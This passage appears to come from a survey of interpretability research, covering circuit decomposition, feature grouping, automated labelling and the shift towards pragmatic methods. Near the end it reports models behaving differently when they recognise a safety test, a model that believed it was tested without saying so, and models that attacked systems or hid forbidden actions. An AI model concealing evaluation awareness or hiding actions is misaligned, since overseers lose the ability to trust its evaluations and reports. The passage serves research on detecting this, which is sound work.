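The six even predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they leave out whatever stops other pathways from promoting different words, so an adversary can destroy the prediction by choosing which of those pathways to keep. The larger circuit is much more robust, but it gives "her" a probability of 1.000 where the model gives 0.586, because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" and not a match with the model.

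For "The prince lost", the team found 160 subcomponents, of which 95 also appear at the same token in the princess circuit. The subcomponents that carry gender differ between the two circuits. Those for the prince respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. If the model runs the princess prompt with only the six core subcomponents for the prince, it predicts "his". The team guesses that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it. Running both prompts with all the subcomponents from either circuit would have been a natural test of the merging argument, but the paper reports no such test.

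The second case is the prompt "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 subcomponents, many of which deal with brackets and other delimiters. Information about the opening bracket reaches the "v" through three attention layers. Information that arrives in one layer helps the next form a more specific query for an opening delimiter. This partly explains why the later heads attend where they do. Removing two MLP subcomponents from the full model cuts the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols such as ")", so it still seems to represent that a delimiter is open.

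An experiment on this circuit shows that ordinary removal tests can mislead. Removing the outputs of the second attention layer at the "v" lowers the probability of ">" in the full model to 0.015. When everything outside the circuit is also removed, the same change leaves the probability at about 1. When an adversary chooses what else to remove, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

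### Changing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does what its description says, changing it should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. The team chose one that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

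For comparison, they trained small additions to the same weight matrix to produce the same change. An addition trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text, but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a task for which the model has a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit supports their interpretation of one subcomponent, but it is not yet a better way to edit models than training.

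### Decomposing only part of a model

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on a chosen set of texts. All other weights go into the leftover matrix Δ, which stays active on ordinary text but must be removable on the chosen texts. They also train on ordinary text at the same time, which keeps the subcomponents from having arbitrary effects there.

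They used this method for a test that comes close to the merging argument. The same four-layer model correctly continues "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They decomposed it for each prompt separately and then for both together. The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents:

| Strong match in | Subcomponents |
|---|---|
| numpy decomposition only | 18 |
| pandas decomposition only | 19 |
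| Both | 32 |
| Neither | 8 |

So 90% of the joint explanation consists of parts that also appear in at least one of the separate ones. This is encouraging, but the prompts are short and almost identical, and the model has probably memorised them. The test also only compares separately trained decompositions, without merging two explanations and running the result.

On a broader task, they extracted 1,638 subcomponents that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. Many of the subcomponents also matter outside CSS, so deleting them all would damage other abilities.

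In a larger model with 12 layers, the researchers found 248 subcomponents for the two import statements. They chose two pairs, each with one subcomponent for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The edited models completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and their predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than good reconstruction is, because training had not optimised for such swaps and the researchers tried only these two pairs.

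### How much tampering the decomposition survives

The merging argument depends on robustness, and VPD's is limited. The team measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's as they gave the adversary more optimisation steps:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would score at most 10.8. With 160 steps, the adversary therefore makes the model far worse than random guessing, even though it can only weaken or remove Δ and the subcomponents that VPD classifies as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect or want complete robustness, because some of these attacks may exploit harmless noise. They suggest requiring a decomposition to survive only the removals that people would realistically make. Merging explanations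 is a less demanding test than a deliberate attack, but nobody has measured how quickly errors grow with the number of merged prompts.

### What happens inside the neurons

VPD keeps the model's own neurons, so it has a problem that transcoders avoid. Many subcomponents of an MLP's first matrix write to the same neurons, so how much one of them affects a subcomponent of the second matrix depends on what else is active.

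VPD's circuits summarise each of these interactions with a single number, which is valid for one prompt. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, because the graph doesn't contain the functions that connect its nodes. Averaging the numbers over many texts doesn't provide those functions either.

These functions may be simple, because unrelated circuits that interacted strongly inside the same neurons would disturb each other, and training should discourage this. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same token. In the first layer, most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores came from related subcomponents or from a few that interact with almost everything. The measure does not account for whether an interaction affects the output, and the team calls the investigation very preliminary.

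Turner and colleagues point out on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the virtual weights between subcomponents in different layers "will exhibit similar genres of interference" to those between transcoder features. Adversarial training tests whether the model can work without a subcomponent, but not whether a particular connection between two subcomponents does anything useful. Even in this small model, 10,000 subcomponents form about 50 million pairs.

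## Turning millions of connections into a readable account (2023–2026)

A description of a model would be very long even if it included only the useful connections and gave the exact strength of each. In Turner and colleagues' tiny one-layer model, preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million connections. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person about 11 years of full-time work.

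Someone could read the whole list and still not understand the model, because a list of correct facts can leave out the rule behind them. Suppose an addition circuit has one lookup feature for each pair of final digits, from 0 and 0 to 9 and 9, or 55 features if order doesn't matter. Each connects to the sum feature for the right final digit. A reader could check all 55 connections without noticing that together they add two digits and drop the carry. Noticing this would let the reader replace the list with one sentence and predict connections before looking at them.

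### Families of features

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that models would turn out to have a lot of structure that makes them easier to understand, just as people can understand a large database because its entries are organised. His main example was the feature family, a group of similar features that differ in one variable, such as orientation, size or colour in vision models. The connections between features vary in the same way, so a single description can cover the circuits of a whole family. For language models, he pointed to neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language.

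Olah also hoped to find such groups automatically from the weights. If related features connect mostly to each other, a map of the connections should place them close together. A small experiment on a vision model had produced such a map for neurons. But most of his examples came from vision models, because superposition had made similar patterns hard to find in language models. Interference weights might also distort a map drawn from raw virtual weights, for example by placing features for peptides next to features for names of games.

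### Features at the wrong level

Families are easier to find if each feature corresponds to a concept of about the right size, but dictionaries often divide concepts too finely. In a larger dictionary, one feature tends to become several more specific ones, as the base64 feature did in 2023. Researchers call this feature splitting. If two connected features each split into ten, one connection can become as many as 100, even though the model has not changed.

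The sparsity penalty can also cause feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off in cases that a more specific one covers. Suppose the word "Texas" should activate a feature for US states and another for Texas, each with a strength of 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The activity penalty of a 2023-style SAE is proportional to their sum, 2. If the Texas feature's direction moves halfway towards the other one, the Texas feature alone can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). This lowers the penalty, but the general feature now responds to every state except Texas. Any rule about states then needs an extra connection from the Texas feature, which someone who studied only the general feature would miss.

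Both problems make it hard to find what different prompts have in common. In one set of twelve prompts that a model completed with "during", no feature was common to all twelve.

### Grouping by hand

Researchers usually deal with this by merging features into supernodes, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the three features for "Digital". A public graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B groups 21 features into five supernodes. This work takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo (2026) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

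The groups also suit only the prompt they were made for. The "Digital" features belong together when only the first letter matters, but their differences could matter in another sentence. Researchers sometimes include a feature with several meanings because one of them fits the prompt. Two graphs can therefore each have a supernode called "Texas" with few features in common, or the same feature can appear under different names. Comparing graphs by label can exaggerate how much they share, while comparing them feature by feature can hide a rule they share.

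### Describing a unit by its causes and effects

Automatic grouping would at least apply the same criteria to every graph. Olah worried that automation would mean having to trust one AI system to check the safety of another, and compared it to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which people can't follow. He wanted people to be able to do the analysis themselves if possible, but accepted that it might need AI. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models will be essential even if reverse engineering succeeds, because the resulting formal description will still need translating into words.

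ADAG is an automated system that traces a circuit, groups its units and labels the groups. The published experiments use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers usually label a unit by the tokens on which it is most active and the tokens its direction promotes. Arora and colleagues say this method has a "locality bias", because a unit may respond to something much earlier in the text or affect an answer much later.

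Among 128 randomly chosen neurons in each layer, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was active at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction.

ADAG therefore gives each unit an attribution profile, which consists of two lists for each prompt. If m is the unit's activation, xᵢ the embedding of token i, and zⱼ the logit of a likely next token j, the entries are

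input attribution = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution = m × ∂zⱼ/∂m

The first list shows which tokens activated the unit, and the second shows which answers it promoted or suppressed.

To group units, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so ADAG is unlikely to group them. Separating such pairs matters because neurons that respond to the same words often push the answer in opposite directions. ADAG averages the scores over all prompts in which both units appear, then applies a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers choose the number of groups.

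On questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, almost no two neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard methods. But the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means clearly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, so another set of 64 groups might be almost as good.

### Do the labels predict anything?

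ADAG has one language model write descriptions of a group and another predict the group's profile from each description. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. For inputs, predictions from the language model's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real profiles, and predictions from the expert's had an average of 0.78. For outputs, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. However, the language model's figures are for the best of 20 descriptions per group, chosen by the same score, which probably explains some of its advantage.

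When the system chose the groups as well, the results on the Dallas question were plausible. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled as promoting the first token of a capital city made the model answer "Texas" instead. Switching off the group for "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when switched off alone.

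The second test was less familiar. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, says that five pills are left over, and asks in a hurry which to take. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for about 150 variations of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched off or doubled each group on the original prompt and generated 50 answers each time. Without any change, 28% of answers contained harmful advice:

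| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are useful discoveries. One responds to "pills" and steers the model towards safe answers, while the other responds to "ridiculous", an unlikely place to look for the cause of bad medical advice. But two of the labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. Someone who relied on these labels to make the model safer would have changed both groups in the wrong direction. ADAG is evidently good at finding groups that affect the model's answers, but people still have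 to test what each group does.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo's method, first posted in November 2025, identifies a feature's role by observing it on several related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. Fixed rules then assign each feature in the graph to one of four roles:

- **Dictionary features** are most active on the same word in nearly every probe.
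- **Concept features** are most active on several related words.
- **Relationship features** are active throughout a phrase, without a clear peak.
- **"Say X" features** are most active on words like "is" or "the", next to the word they seem to promote.

One layer-20 feature in Gemma 2 2B shows why a single prompt is not enough to name a feature. On the Dallas prompt, it is most active on "is", so it could be detecting that word. On the probes, it is also strongly active on "as" and "the", usually shortly before "capital". The rules therefore name it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and anyone who disagrees with a label can see which rule produced it.

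For the Dallas prompt, the rules grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with scores of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. The human version scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement, but used less than a twentieth as many features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by weakening the features for one state, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. They used Texas as the second state and each of the other 49 states as the first. The swap worked 40 times with their groups for Texas and 38 times with the human-made ones. It never worked with random features from the same layers, and it worked at most six times with the most influential features chosen regardless of meaning.

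They then used the same rules on other kinds of question:

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

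For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and often searched for a strength that worked, so these are success rates for the best setting found. They ran the same search for the random features, which makes the comparison fair. In three of the four tasks, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, so suppressing an answer is poor evidence that a label is right.

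The swaps show that the groups contain features for the right concepts. They are weaker evidence about the connections between groups, because amplifying features that promote "Austin" can make the model output "Austin" regardless of how it normally reaches that answer. All the tasks have the same two-step form, and Birardi and Paulo did not measure how much the results depend on the thresholds in their rules.

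### Is a complete account worth pursuing?

Both systems summarise how a model handles a narrow set of prompts. Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards an account of the whole model.

Olah argued for the larger goal in 2023 because the most important safety claims concern worst cases. People want to know that a model will never lie to or manipulate them, and good average behaviour can't establish that. With a complete set of features, researchers might be able to check each one, though he called this idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought it could well fail.

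He also thought that detailed work keeps researchers from misleading themselves. Someone looking for a dog detector in a vision model may think they have found one too early in the network, because features for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head. Tracing the circuit would reveal the mistake. Most research could then use simpler, higher-level descriptions, just as mathematicians rarely work from axioms. Researchers could still check those descriptions against the details when necessary.

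Bushnaq and colleagues also want to explain the whole model, and they propose merging explanations of single prompts to get there. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is optimistic for a different reason. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that ordinary neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, which treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

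On this view, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need dictionaries to find understandable units. But the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. And even understandable neurons could have too many connections to read.

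In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal.

The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly trying to improve reconstruction scores. Practical tasks were more informative. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

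His main example is a safety evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. This method, which required neither a circuit nor an account of the whole model, made Claude less likely to treat the evaluation as a test, so the results became informative again.

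Olah and Nanda both worry about researchers fooling themselves, but they propose different safeguards. Olah wants to trace any claim back to the network's parts, while Nanda wants to test whether the claim helps with a task. A practical test can show that partial understanding is useful, but the Sonnet example doesn't show that partial understanding would be enough to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour. A complete account might be enough, if researchers could produce one. Nanda's team left open whether the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment.

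Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move, and Lindsey gives practical reasons for it. Anthropic needs to investigate cases where its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. The team still does basic research, including work that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

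One such approach skips circuits and translates activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked such findings by other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful explanation. The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they do not show which earlier activations produced the one described.
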